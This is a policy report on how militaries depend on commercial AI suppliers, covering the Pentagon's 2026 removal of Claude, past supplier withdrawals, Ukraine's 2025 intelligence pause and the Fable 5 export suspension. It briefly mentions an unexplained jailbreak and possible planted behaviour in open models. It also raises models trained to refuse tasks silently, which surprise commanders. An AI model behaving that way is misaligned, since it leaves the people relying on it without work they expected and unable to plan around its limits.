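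Former officials also took Anthropic's side. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse lists supporting briefs from former service secretaries, other former senior national security officials, and former secretary of defense Leon Panetta, who filed jointly with the Institute for Security and Technology. People who have run military departments have no obvious interest in giving contractors a veto, so their support carries more weight than the industry's.

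The Pentagon would risk learning less about the models it buys. When a supplier admits that its model is unreliable at some task, the buyer can test for the weakness and plan around it. If the company could lose all its defence work by admitting this, it may prefer to sign without comment and train the model to avoid the task. The commander would then face the surprise refusal that Katsas described, and the contract would contain no warning of it.

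Nobody has yet shown that a company dropped or hid a safeguard because of the dispute. The evidence is mainly statements by people who wanted Anthropic to win, and the appeals court found in April that Anthropic had not shown that its own speech was chilled during the litigation. A smaller supplier that could not afford two federal lawsuits might react differently. Its silence would be hard to detect, because there would be no record of a safeguard it never proposed.

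### What other suppliers accepted

OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. Public information about the deal's safeguards is only indirect. OpenAI and the department reportedly agreed on a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a leaked internal memorandum. He was writing about a rival on the day he lost a major customer, so his judgement is weak evidence of how well the layer works.

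The best evidence on Google and xAI is Hegseth's instruction of 9 January that any new Pentagon contract for AI services must allow any lawful use. His remark that other vendors had never raised Anthropic's concerns is further evidence, but he was bargaining at the time and Lin's order does not record which vendors he meant. Some employees of Google and OpenAI disagree with him and filed a brief supporting Anthropic in a personal capacity.

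| Supplier | Position on "all lawful uses" | Other safeguards on the record |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Refused for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare | Alignment training; a monitor that cannot block requests; no access to deployed models |
| OpenAI | Reached a deal after Anthropic's refusal | A reported "safety layer", with no public account in the litigation of how it works |
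| Google, xAI | The January instruction requires the clause in any new contract | None described in the California order |

A supplier that signs a clause allowing all lawful uses can still deliver a model that refuses some of them, replace that model with a stricter one, or filter requests on servers it controls. If OpenAI's safety layer can block requests during an operation, OpenAI has a power that Anthropic did not have over Claude Gov. A programme office comparing suppliers therefore needs to know who runs the servers and who approves each new version, as well as what the contract permits.

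## When a supplier leaves or is removed

A withdrawal is the end of a supplier's support, whether the company leaves, the government removes it or another authority orders it to stop. It can take away the whole model, while a use restriction blocks only some of its functions. If the army tool lost its supplier, analysts might lose the ranking the same day, or they might keep using it for a year with nobody to repair it. The outcome depends mainly on who holds the model's weights.

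### What stops, and how soon

A supplier provides access to the model, a licence to use it, new versions, security fixes, and support staff cleared to work on secret systems. These may end at different times. No public study has measured how long a military system lasts without each of them, so the periods in the table are estimates.

| What ends | If the supplier hosts the model | If the government holds the weights |
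|---|---|---|
| Access | The tool fails within minutes of the supplier closing the account | No effect while the government's own hardware works |
| Licence | The supplier can enforce the end date by closing the account | The model still runs, but using it may breach the contract from that day |
| New versions | The old version works until the supplier retires it, perhaps in a year or two | Years for a stable task, months if the enemy or the sensors change quickly |
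| Security fixes | Until someone finds a serious flaw, which could be next week | The same, though an isolated network buys time |
| Cleared support staff | Until the first fault that the integrator cannot repair | The same, though government engineers can at least inspect the files |

A model with fixed weights will give the same result for a given image in two years as it does today, but the images it receives will have changed. Suppose the army tool completed 3,000 trials without a failure, and the share of its images that are of an untested kind grows by one percentage point each month. The upper bound on its failure rate rises from 0.1% to about 5.1% after five months and about 12% after a year. If the army can accept a worst case of 5%, it has a little under five months to retrain or replace the model. The actual failure rate may be lower, but the bound gives the programme office a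 date to plan around.

Anthropic could not switch off a running copy of Claude Gov, the national security version of Claude, but the Pentagon still needed the company for new versions and for engineers who understood the model.

### The removal of Claude

The Pentagon's removal of Claude, after the dispute over contract terms, is the best-documented withdrawal of a commercial model from military use. The Pentagon ended the relationship itself and allowed six months for the removal. In his announcement, quoted in Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026), Hegseth also said that Anthropic would keep serving the department for the time being. Many claims about what followed come from unnamed sources, so the table attributes each one.

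| Date in 2026 | Days after the order | Event or claim | Who said so |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 February | 0 | Order to stop using Claude within six months | Trump and Hegseth, in public |
| Early March | About 3 | Tests of rival models begin | An unnamed senior official |
| 17 March | 18 | The move cannot start for more than a month | Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer |
| 1 May | 63 | Eight companies have agreements covering classified systems | The Pentagon |
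| 27 August | 181 | The six-month limit passes | |
| 10 September | 195 | About 90% of the classified work has moved | Emil Michael |
| Late September | About 215 | Claude is still in use | Several people who spoke to the BBC |
| 5 October | 220 | Use has ceased | A Pentagon spokesperson |
| 20 November | 266 | No use for "war activities" | Michael |

**What depended on Claude.** *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), published the day before the order, lists intelligence analysis, modelling and simulation among Claude's mission-critical uses. *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, a brief for Congress by Harris and Cho, adds operational planning and cyber operations. Much of this work went through Palantir's Maven Smart System. According to *Problemy Pentagonu z AI*, a summary of BBC findings by the Polish broadcaster TVN24, people familiar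 with the work said analysts used Maven to go through satellite images and drone footage, then passed the data to Claude and other language models, which helped identify possible targets and prepare one-page reports for superiors. Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic* cites a Washington Post report that Maven, with Claude embedded in it, was supplying and ranking targets for the campaign in Iran.

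Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, said in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* that Claude worked more like a chatbot on top of existing software and had no connection to weapons. Removing it would therefore slow down analysts and planners but would not disable any weapons.

Sources disagree about how hard it would be for Palantir to replace Anthropic's AI in Maven. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that Maven used multiple prompts and workflows built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. One of them said Palantir would have to substitute another model and rebuild parts of its software, according to CNA's *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software*. But a source close to Palantir told Scientific American that it was "simple to swap out the models and to install new ones".

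Both accounts can be true. An engineer can load another model in minutes, and ordinary code written with Claude Code keeps running after the tool is removed. Palantir probably rebuilt the parts of Maven that called Claude while running: the instructions Maven sent, the answer format it expected, and the next step that used the answer. Palantir has not published what it changed, so this is an inference from how such software usually works.

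**What users lost.** Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026), a Reuters report of 19 March, gives the fullest account of how losing Claude affected users, though nearly all its sources are anonymous. One official said staff were sometimes searching large datasets by hand in Microsoft Excel, a job Claude used to do. Developers lost Claude Code and expected to lose the agents they had built to sift data. Some staff were deliberately slow to replace Claude, and the chief information officer of one federal agency planned to delay, expecting a settlement before the deadline.

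These complaints date from the first three weeks, when users had lost a familiar tool and few had a replacement. They are good evidence of the initial disruption, but they cannot show how much capability the Pentagon had lost by the autumn.

While testing replacements for Anthropic's Claude, the Pentagon asked 25 "power users" which rival model they favoured, a senior official told Bloomberg (*Pentagon tests rival AI models in race to replace Anthropic*, carried by The Star, 2026). The candidates came from OpenAI, Google and xAI, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). In early June, the Pentagon had not announced which would take over.

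Experienced users can quickly tell whether a model is awkward or slow, but they are much less likely to find a rare error. If each of the 25 users had tried a model on 40 tasks, a fault that appears once in 1,000 uses would have had a 37% chance of never appearing. Even if it had appeared, someone would still have had to recognise it. The users' preferences were probably only part of the evaluation, since the department also runs its own tests before it installs a model. The department has not published results from the users' evaluation or from its own tests.

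**How long the move took**

Stanley's estimate, reported in Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026), was for the Anthropic products US forces were using in operations in Iran. Joe Saunders, head of the government contractor RunSafe Security, told Reuters that certifying a replacement system for a classified network could take 12 to 18 months. The Pentagon moved faster than that. By 1 May it had agreements for its classified systems with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle, Nvidia, SpaceX and Reflection AI, according to TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia*. On 10 September Michael told reporters that all the Maven work had moved "months ago", according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026).

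Much of the difference may be because Saunders was describing the replacement of a whole system, while the Pentagon kept Maven and replaced a component. The Pentagon may also have shortened its usual checks, but no public record shows whether it did.

Michael said that Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than both. In March, an IT contractor had told Reuters that Claude was the best model and that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Michael was defending a decision the contractor disliked, and the suppliers had released new versions in the six months between their remarks. Without test results, nobody outside the department can tell whether its analysts now have a better or worse tool.

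According to one official in Vincent's report, work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with Claude. That gap mostly reflects the restrictions of GenAI.mil, where the official could not build agents or connect the model to an inbox. Claude's removal did not cause the gap, because Claude had never been on that platform. ChatGPT and Grok joined Google's Gemini there only on 31 August, according to Vincent's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026).

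The spokesperson told MeriTalk that the department "has ceased the use of Anthropic products". The statement came 39 days after the six-month limit. A law firm's note, Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026), gives the department's deadline as 30 September, which suggests that officials had been working to a later deadline. TVN24 says the reason for the delay is unknown.

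The people who spoke to the BBC said the department was still using Claude the week before the announcement, for intelligence work and in support of operations against Iran. This fits Michael's figure of 90% if the remaining work was outside Maven, but contradicts him if analysts were still using Claude inside Maven. On 20 November a CNBC interviewer asked Michael whether the Pentagon was using Claude. He answered, "Not for sort of war activities", and also excluded supply-chain activities and the tasks that Anthropic refuses. The exchange appears in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a weak source that reposts other outlets' material. If the quotation is accurate, he did not rule out other uses, and the 220 days run to the announcement, which may not be when removal was complete.

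The figure also excludes contractors. The Pentagon ordered them to report how much they relied on Anthropic's products and asked some to certify that they had stopped using them. According to Mondaq's note, a contractor has no duty to remove Claude until a contracting officer directs it to in writing. Companies that the department's statement did not cover may therefore still be removing it.

### If Anthropic had left without notice

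The Pentagon set its own deadline and could overrun it, but a supplier that left might not allow that. If Anthropic had left, the Pentagon's hosting arrangements would have limited the immediate disruption. Claude Gov would have kept running on the classified servers, although the cloud company might have hesitated to run a model whose owner had ended the licence. Anything that staff or contractors reached through Anthropic's own servers could have stopped working within minutes.

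The later effects would have been harder to see. One source told the BBC that Pentagon staff used Anthropic's tools, including its Mythos models, throughout the dispute. If Anthropic had left, it would have supplied no new models, and its engineers would not have answered questions about the old ones or given the help with the move that Amodei had offered.

The 2026 timetable allows a rough estimate of how long work would have gone without a model if all access had ended suddenly. Stanley said in mid-March that the move could not start for over a month, which puts the earliest start at around day 50. If tasks had then moved at a steady pace until day 220, the average task would have gone without a model for 135 days. This estimate is probably too high for the most important work, because Michael's account puts the Maven move well before September, and officials with no model would have hurried.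 But even 50 days would be a long time for analysts to work by hand during a war.

### Two departures begun by companies

Google gave far more notice when it left Project Maven, the Pentagon programme for analysing drone footage from which the Maven Smart System later grew. Thousands of Google employees signed a petition against the work in spring 2018. On 1 June, Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would not renew its contract, which was due to expire in March 2019. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) says Google walked away "after a damaging internal fight", but the Pentagon had about nine months to prepare.

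Google had also said that it was providing open-source software for recognising objects in unclassified images, so another contractor could still use these basic tools after Google left. In March 2019 The Intercept reported on an internal email in which a Google executive said an unnamed company would take over the work and use ordinary Google cloud services for part of it. Palantir later became the main company behind Maven. The programme survived and grew, though the Pentagon has not published any measure of how much time or accuracy it lost.

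Microsoft's withdrawal in September 2025 was narrower and much faster. On 6 August that year, The Guardian, with +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military signals-intelligence agency, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Microsoft opened a review, and on 25 September its president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had "ceased and disabled" some services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry, including cloud storage and AI services. The Guardian reported that Microsoft had told Israeli officials only days earlier. Microsoft kept its other contracts with the ministry, including those for cyber security.

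The newspaper report appeared seven weeks before the announcement, so the unit had a longer warning than the formal notice suggests. The Guardian's sources said that the unit moved its data out of Microsoft's European data centre within days of the report and planned to transfer it to Amazon's cloud. An unnamed Israeli security official told the Associated Press that the decision would not damage the unit's operational capabilities. The official's statement is weak evidence, because officials rarely admit to such damage, but a quick move is plausible for recordings because any cloud company can store the files. Less is known about how the unit replaced the AI services, which would be the closer parallel to replacing Claude.

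The Israeli case also shows that a host can withdraw its services on limited information. Smith said Microsoft had relied on its own business records and had not looked at the customer's content. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts either, but it did not run the servers. Microsoft could disable the services itself because it ran the servers its customer used.

### Interchangeable models

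Michael told reporters that relying on a single model had been a mistake, whatever one thought of the dispute with Anthropic, because any supplier's model might fall behind its rivals. Engineers deal with this kind of dependence by putting a layer of software between the users and the models. In the army tool, the layer would work like this:

1. The tool sends it a request, such as a batch of drone images to rank.
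2. The layer records the request and checks it against the army's rules.
3. It chooses a model and translates the request into the form that this model expects.
4. It converts the answer into a standard form, with an object type, a position and a score, and rejects an answer that does not fit.
5. If the model fails or refuses, the layer tries another model or tells the analyst to sort by hand.
6. It records the answer, the model and the version.

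The screen, the rules and the records then stay the same when the model changes. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) argues that the state should own such a layer. The paper defines decision sovereignty as a state's authoritative control over six elements of an AI-supported decision process.

| Element | What the state controls | In the army tool |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Which outputs may inform which actions | A ranking may decide what an analyst opens first, but not what a unit attacks |
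| Routing | Which model or person receives each task | One model reads images, another reads reports, and unclear cases go to an analyst |
| Version | When to change, keep or restore a model | The old version stays until the programme office approves a new one |
| Constraint | Refusals, limits on use and when to involve a senior person | The army's rules, and not the supplier's, settle what the tool declines |
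| Audit | Logs and the origin of data | The army can find every ranking that a faulty version produced |
| Action | Final approval | A commander approves any change to a patrol route |

Wei and Shu argue that a person can be in the loop without the state being in control, because a supplier may already have determined which options that person sees. A supplier can do this without bad intent, by training the model to refuse some requests, updating it, threatening to withdraw, or withholding information that would explain an odd answer. Over time, officials may also come to expect only what the dominant model does well. Wei and Shu would let the state buy the best commercial models and keep them in an advisory role, rather than build every model itself.

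The paper's most practical proposal is that buyers check whether the mission can continue if one supplier changes its policy, withdraws its service or fails certification. A unit could test this by switching off the main model for a day without warning and counting how many rankings arrive late or not at all. Wei and Shu also point out that a system that stops when its model is unavailable may do less harm than one that carries on without it, but is still brittle if nothing can take the model's place.

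They acknowledge that their argument is conceptual. They built no system, switched no models and measured no delay, and they list measures of "substitution resilience" as future work. Their design is a public version of what they call the Energetic Paradigm. They keep its internal methods as a trade secret, so other researchers cannot check whether the full version works. The removal of Claude partly supports their argument, because Michael's account suggests that Maven could change models within months. But the removal also shows that a platform built to hold different models can still need rebuilding.

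A software layer cannot fully deliver the constraint element. The army's software can block a request that a model would have accepted, but it cannot make a model do something that the supplier trained it to refuse. It can only try another model, which may have similar limits. According to TechSpot, several of the companies that signed agreements in May have said that their technology will not be used for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. The government has more control over open models, such as Nvidia's Nemotron, because its engineers can inspect and modify them. Reflection AI also plans open models but had not released one when it signed.

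Ownership of the layer is a larger problem. In the Pentagon's main system, Palantir supplies the platform through which users reach the models. The department's AI chief says in Croxton's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026) that this platform has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data. Although the Pentagon has reduced its dependence on one model supplier, it now relies more heavily on Palantir as its integrator. If Palantir withdrew, analysts could be left without a familiar way to use the models, even with eight model suppliers under contract.

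A shared layer can also fail by itself. Suppose two models are each available 99% of the time and fail independently, and the layer is available 99.9% of the time. A user with one model and no layer would be without service for about 3.7 days a year. With both models and the layer, this falls to about 10 hours, nearly all of it caused by the layer. But if both models run on the same cloud host, a failure there stops both, and most of the benefit of having a second model is lost.

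### Prompts, tests and habits

Even with a good layer, a system gradually adapts to the model it uses. The integrator writes the army tool's standing instructions by trial and error. If the old model kept mistaking water tanks for fuel trucks, somebody added a sentence about water tanks. A new model may not need that sentence, or may respond to it by ignoring every object near water. Models also score objects differently, so an alert that sounds above 0.8 may work well with a model that gives lower scores and sound constantly with one that gives higher scores, even if both rank the objects in the same order.

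Small differences between models add up in a workflow with many steps. If a replacement model gives a usable answer 99% of the time, and a workflow calls it ten times in a row, the sequence succeeds only about 90% of the time (0.99^10). The old model may have had the same raw error rate, but developers had months to find its failures and write code around them. This is probably why swapping one model for another can still force an integrator to rebuild software.

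Agents are harder to move to another model than single prompts are. A developer building an agent has to learn how a particular model plans, how it calls other software and when it stops without finishing a task. The layer can translate the format of a command, but it cannot make another model choose the same steps. The developers who expected to lose their agents in March therefore had more reason to complain than those who only had to reword prompts.

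Tests are easier to carry over, provided the government owns them. In the earlier example, the army's analysts spent some 10,000 hours judging the objects in 3,000 rankings. Because those judgements are about the images rather than the model, the programme office can reuse them to test a second model for little more than the cost of computing time. If the first supplier owns the test set, the office has to pay for the work twice. A reused set may also contain few of the images that would confuse the new model, because testers tend to add cases that caused trouble for the old one.

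Kahn expects a somewhat higher risk of automation bias soon after a change, because users, too, keep checking for Claude's mistakes while its replacement makes different ones. An analyst who has learned that the army tool overlooks antennas on roofs will look for antennas. If the new model overlooks trucks under trees instead, that check won't catch the error. The people who knew the old model best have the most to unlearn, and managers would naturally ask them to judge the new one.

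The best protection is to keep a second model in regular use. If the army's 200 units make 1,000 rankings an hour and the layer sends a tenth of them to the second model, that model will have 3,000 real uses in 30 hours. Analysts learn its faults, and the integrator finds out which prompts do not work with it. The army has to pay for two models and two rounds of testing, and it gives up some of the best features of each because the layer can depend only on what both can do. Some analysts will receive slightly worse rankings in normal operation so that all of them still have rankings after a withdrawal. For an army outside the United States, a second model may not be enough if both come from American companies, because the US government could order both companies to stop.

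## When another state ends its support

Suppose the army tool belongs to a European ally of the United States, and its main and reserve models both come from American companies. Neither company wants to lose the customer, but the US government could order both by letter to stop supplying their models on the same day.

### How an order reaches the ally's system

A government can intervene at several points between a supplier and a foreign army, and the army may not notice straight away.

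| What the foreign government does | What the ally loses | When the ally notices |
|---|---|---|
| Puts an export control on the model | The right to use it without a licence | Within hours if the supplier hosts it; otherwise when the ally needs a new version |
| Orders a company to close a service | A data portal or cloud account | At the next login |
| Stops sharing intelligence or mission data | New images, target coordinates or lists of threats | At once for coordinates; over months for lists that age slowly |
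| Refuses software updates | Fixes and new functions | When somebody finds a serious flaw, or the enemy changes its equipment |
| Bars its own contractors from using a supplier | A component inside a product that the ally buys from one of those contractors | When the contractor delivers a version without it |

When an export control takes effect, the supplier closes the ally's account and the platform's next request returns an error. The failure is obvious because the analyst sees an empty screen. If the images stop arriving instead, the model still works and may keep ranking old ones, and the list will look normal unless the screen shows the age of each image.

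A ban on contractors affects allies less directly. The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic applies to American defence work, but an integrator that sells the same platform to the Pentagon and an ally may not want to maintain two versions. The ally could then lose a model that its own government never objected to.

Export controls can also weaken the supplier's ability to make repairs. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that American rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. A control on a model's weights would therefore keep some of the supplier's own engineers from working on the model, possibly including those needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

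### Ukraine in March 2025

The United States paused military aid to Ukraine on 3 March 2025 and resumed it on 11 March, while its training and advisory missions continued, according to SOF News' *IG Report to Congress on Ukraine* (2025). Accounts differ on when intelligence sharing stopped. The Kyiv Independent (2025) gives 5 March, but the Daily Herald carried an account from a Ukrainian officer in Russia's Kursk region who said he last received an American coordinate for a long-range drone strike on 3 March.

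Ukraine's loss of satellite images is the closest parallel to losing an AI service. Ukraine had been using an American portal to get commercial images that the US government had bought. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which runs the portal, told ABC News that it had suspended access under the administration's directive on Ukraine (Seyler, 2025). Maxar, a US satellite company whose images were on the portal, confirmed that it had disabled Ukraine's access (DW, 2025). It did so to carry out the US government's decision, not because of a dispute with Ukraine.

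The Institute for the Study of War (2025) noted that Ukraine could reportedly still access images it had bought through its own accounts. Ukraine's access therefore depended partly on who had signed the contract, even though the same company could have taken both sets of images.

Accounts differ on whether the pause affected warnings of Russian attacks. The institute cites two US defence officials who told CNN that Washington was still sharing intelligence for defence but had scaled back what Ukraine could use for its own strikes. Meduza's *U.S. pause on intelligence sharing with Ukraine* (2025) reports that American sources told The New York Times the pause had affected warnings of drone and missile attacks.

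TIME reported that the pause hurt Ukraine's medium- and long-range strikes. Crews of HIMARS, an American rocket launcher, had relied on US intelligence and now had to find targets with their own drones. Ukraine had two of its own satellites and one from Germany, and France offered some help, but The Kyiv Independent described Maxar's contribution as far more comprehensive.

The best evidence of the overall effect comes from US European Command's assessment to the Special Inspector General for Operation Atlantic Resolve (2025), who reports to Congress on American activities related to Ukraine. The command found that the eight-day halt "had tangible effect" on the conflict and "significant residual effects" on later deliveries, including fuses and artillery ammunition, according to The Japan Times (2025). A US military command has little reason to exaggerate the harm done by its own president's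 decision, but the finding covers the whole halt in aid and cannot show how much of the damage came from the missing intelligence.

Ukraine's military reported little effect at the front in the first days of the pause, but it had good reason not to reveal any harm to Russia. Ukraine lost significant territory in Kursk in the same period (Kasapoğlu, 2025). Russia had already been attacking there for months, so the timing alone doesn't prove that the pause caused the losses.

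### The F-35 and its supposed kill switch

The pause also revived a claim that Washington can remotely disable the F-35, an American fighter that many allies fly. In March 2025 a spokesman for the German defence company Hensoldt told the newspaper Bild that the "kill switch" was more than a rumour, but he offered no technical evidence. He added that it would be easier to block the aircraft's mission-planning system. The Pentagon's F-35 office and defence officials in Belgium and Switzerland denied that a kill switch existed.

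Nobody has publicly shown that the F-35 has a secret switch that would let the American government ground an ally's aircraft. Denials cannot fully settle the question, because most buyers cannot inspect all of the aircraft's software, but the American government would hardly need such a switch to ground them.

The aircraft identifies enemy radars using mission data files, which describe the signals that different systems emit. American and partner staff prepare these files at laboratories in the United States. A squadron that stopped receiving them could still take off, but its aircraft would become worse at recognising new or modified threats, much as the army tool does when the enemy changes its camouflage.

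The F-35 also depends on American software for maintenance records and on a shared supply of spare parts. In 2016 GAO warned that a failure at either of two central points in the maintenance system could take the entire fleet offline, because neither had a backup. Without spare parts, an air force would gradually lose the use of its aircraft as components wore out. Israel reduced its exposure by negotiating rights to add its own systems and do more of its own maintenance. Other buyers have generally not obtained these rights.

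In February 2026 the Dutch state secretary for defence, Gijs Tuinman, suggested that Europeans could "jailbreak" the F-35 as people do with phones, but he gave no details. Even if engineers could break into the software, they would still have to collect their own data on Russian radars and find somebody to make the parts.

### Who switched off Fable 5

On Friday 12 June 2026, at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter that caused the suspension of Fable 5, a model the company had released to the public three days earlier. The letter also covered Mythos 5, a related model with fewer safeguards for selected users. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order applied to any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

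The government had targeted foreigners, but Anthropic disabled both models for everyone that night, including Americans, because it could not reliably sort its users by nationality, as Rozenshtein explains. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

The dispute was about a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. David Sacks, the White House's former AI chief, said the method made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the method had found only minor, known vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. Commerce held no formal review with other agencies. S&P Global (2026) reported that Commerce's export control chief, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that none was required.

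According to Ghaffary and Eastland's *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, the US Commerce Department eased the limits on Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days. Anthropic began restoring access the next day. In a letter to Anthropic, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the company had pledged to address the models' security risks and to work with the government on standards for future models.

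Their legal basis remains doubtful. Commerce can impose a licence requirement immediately by sending a company an "is informed" letter, as it did to block sales of advanced chips to China. But a user in London who sends a question to a model in the United States never receives the weights. Rozenshtein doubts that such remote use counts as an export, and points out that the House had passed a bill in January to extend export law to remote access. The Harvard Law Review adds that Commerce cited a rule on military-intelligence users from certain countries, including Russia and China, but restricted foreigners from every country.

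Foreign governments were affected to different degrees.

| Organisation | Before the order | During the suspension | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI (UK) | Had tested both models before release | A minister told the Lords that both were unavailable worldwide | Ran Mythos 5 in its July exercise |
| ENISA (the EU's cyber security agency) | Had an invitation to use Mythos | Learned that it would not get access | Began testing Mythos 5 in September |
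| Cisco and Dragos (US companies) | Used Mythos Preview, an earlier version | Kept it | |

Accounts differ on what the EU lost. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) says the EU lost its access days after Anthropic offered it. The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*, drawing on Bloomberg, describes an invitation that Anthropic withdrew before ENISA could use it. The second version fits better with ENISA starting its tests only in September, after months of talks, so the EU probably had not yet been able to use Mythos when the offer was withdrawn.

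Britain asked the White House for an exemption and had "zero chance" of getting one, according to an unnamed source quoted in The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. The article reports that hospitals and government researchers lost a tool they had built into their work. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few of them can have depended on it heavily. Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, warned that the ban had direct implications for defence because the most capable models now support drones, counter-drone systems and cyber security. In his reported remarks, he did not name any British military system that had stopped working.

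The order was alarming mainly because of its speed. A member of the House of Lords said that Anthropic had less than 90 minutes to comply (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). If the army tool had depended on Fable 5, its analysts might have lost the ranking mid-shift.

A supplier can also keep a new model from an ally without any public order. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September without first giving AISI access for testing, according to a Financial Times report summarised in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* says UK officials feared a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies.

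### Britain, NATO and Palantir

Britain and NATO also depend on American integrators. In March 2025 NATO bought a version of Palantir's Maven Smart System for Allied Command Operations, the headquarters that plans and runs its military operations. That September the UK Ministry of Defence announced a partnership with Palantir that could lead to £750m of work over five years. It then awarded the company a contract worth about £240m without competition.

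Swiss army experts who assessed Palantir's software could not rule out American access to the data, and they expected to depend on the company's specialists in a crisis. Switzerland did not buy the software. Palantir denies that customers lose control of their data.

The British ministry answers such criticism by saying that its data stay under its own control. This addresses the risk that someone in the United States might read the data, but an army can own every image in a database and still be unable to search it if the software stops. An American order might at first stop only updates and support if Britain runs the servers, but it might stop the whole service immediately if Palantir or an American cloud company runs them.

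Location is a poor guide to which of these would happen. Amro Awad, a researcher quoted in the Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access*, says that foreign companies own and operate most of the large-scale computing in Britain. They operate it through a control plane, the software that starts and stops machines and controls who may use them. People in an office in Seattle can therefore control a data centre in England.

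techUK, a trade body, argues that the decisive question is whether Britain can independently test a system under real operating conditions. Testing matters, but a thoroughly tested system can still disappear overnight. Asked about reliance on foreign AI, Luke Pollard gave a broader answer, as Allison reports in the UK Defence Journal: the government manages it through "close cooperation with trusted allies", work with industry and investment at home. A Commons committee was less confident. After the Anthropic order it advised the government not to rely on allies to guarantee its technology, according to Computer Weekly.

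When NATO announced that it had bought Maven, it stressed that the purchase took only six months from requirement to contract, and said little about what would happen if support ended. An American general leads Allied Command Operations, so Washington could hardly cut off the whole headquarters without hampering its own officers. Britain and other member states that use Palantir in their national forces do not have this protection.

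### National models

A government could try to build a model at home. Britain is spending £1.6bn on what it calls sovereign AI, made up of £500m to invest in AI companies and £1.1bn for a hardware plan, which includes up to £400m to buy new types of chip. This money covers the civilian economy as well as defence. British industry has also announced plans for a "fully sovereign frontier AI model", with BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK among the partners, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*.

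The cost of such a model depends on how good it has to be. Lord Tarassenko, an adviser to the Alan Turing Institute, told the Lords that the institute could lead a team to train one for "millions of pounds, not billions of dollars". That might pay for a model that sorts patrol reports, but it is much less likely to pay for a rival to Mythos 5. The University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026) summarises a preprint by Woodward and Rogoyski, who think that competing directly with the United States and China is all but impossible for a country of Britain's size.

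France has gone further than Britain in putting a domestic model into military use. In December 2025 its armed forces ministry signed an agreement with Mistral that gives all the French armed services access to the company's models, on infrastructure under French control. An American order to Anthropic or OpenAI would not affect these models. But Mistral trains on American chips from Nvidia, and the United States already controls exports of advanced chips. A chip embargo would leave the existing models running but make new ones harder to train. France has published neither the agreement's value nor a comparison between Mistral's models and American ones on military tasks, so outsiders cannot tell how much capability it gives up by using Mistral.

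### Open-weight models on national hardware

An army can also download an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the weights for anyone to use, and run it on its own machines. No foreign government can then cut off access by closing an account. American export rules also give the army some protection, because they make an exception for widely published software.

Running a finished model takes far less hardware than training one. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte, which fits in the memory of one or two large servers. The army's 200 units make 1,000 rankings an hour, covering 400,000 objects, or about 111 a second. If one server could assess ten objects a second, the army would need 12 servers, plus spares and a second site in case the enemy bombed the first.

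According to RUSI, some open models are closing in on the best closed ones at cyber tasks, but closed models are still ahead on the hardest work. RUSI also doubts the popular estimate that open models trail by only a few months. The army tool may work almost as well with last year's model, but a unit defending networks has to keep up with its attackers. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported in March 2026 that over 18 months the best public models had gone from making almost no progress in a simulated attack on a company network to completing more than half of the necessary steps, at about £65 an attempt. A defender with an 18-month-old model would be preparing for much weaker attacks than current models can carry out.

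Many of the most popular open models are Chinese, and scans cannot rule out planted behaviour in them. Woodward and Rogoyski also identify a political difficulty. The United States has reportedly considered restricting its own organisations' use of Chinese open models. If it asked allies to do the same and they agreed, Washington would in effect control both their main supply of models and their fallback.

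### Joint holdings and accepted dependence

Several allies could keep a shared copy of an American model in a data centre that they jointly own and staff. NATO already owns a fleet of radar aircraft in a similar way. A shared copy would spread the cost and remain available if any one country lost its account. However, moving the weights abroad might need an American licence, and the allies would still depend on the supplier for new versions.

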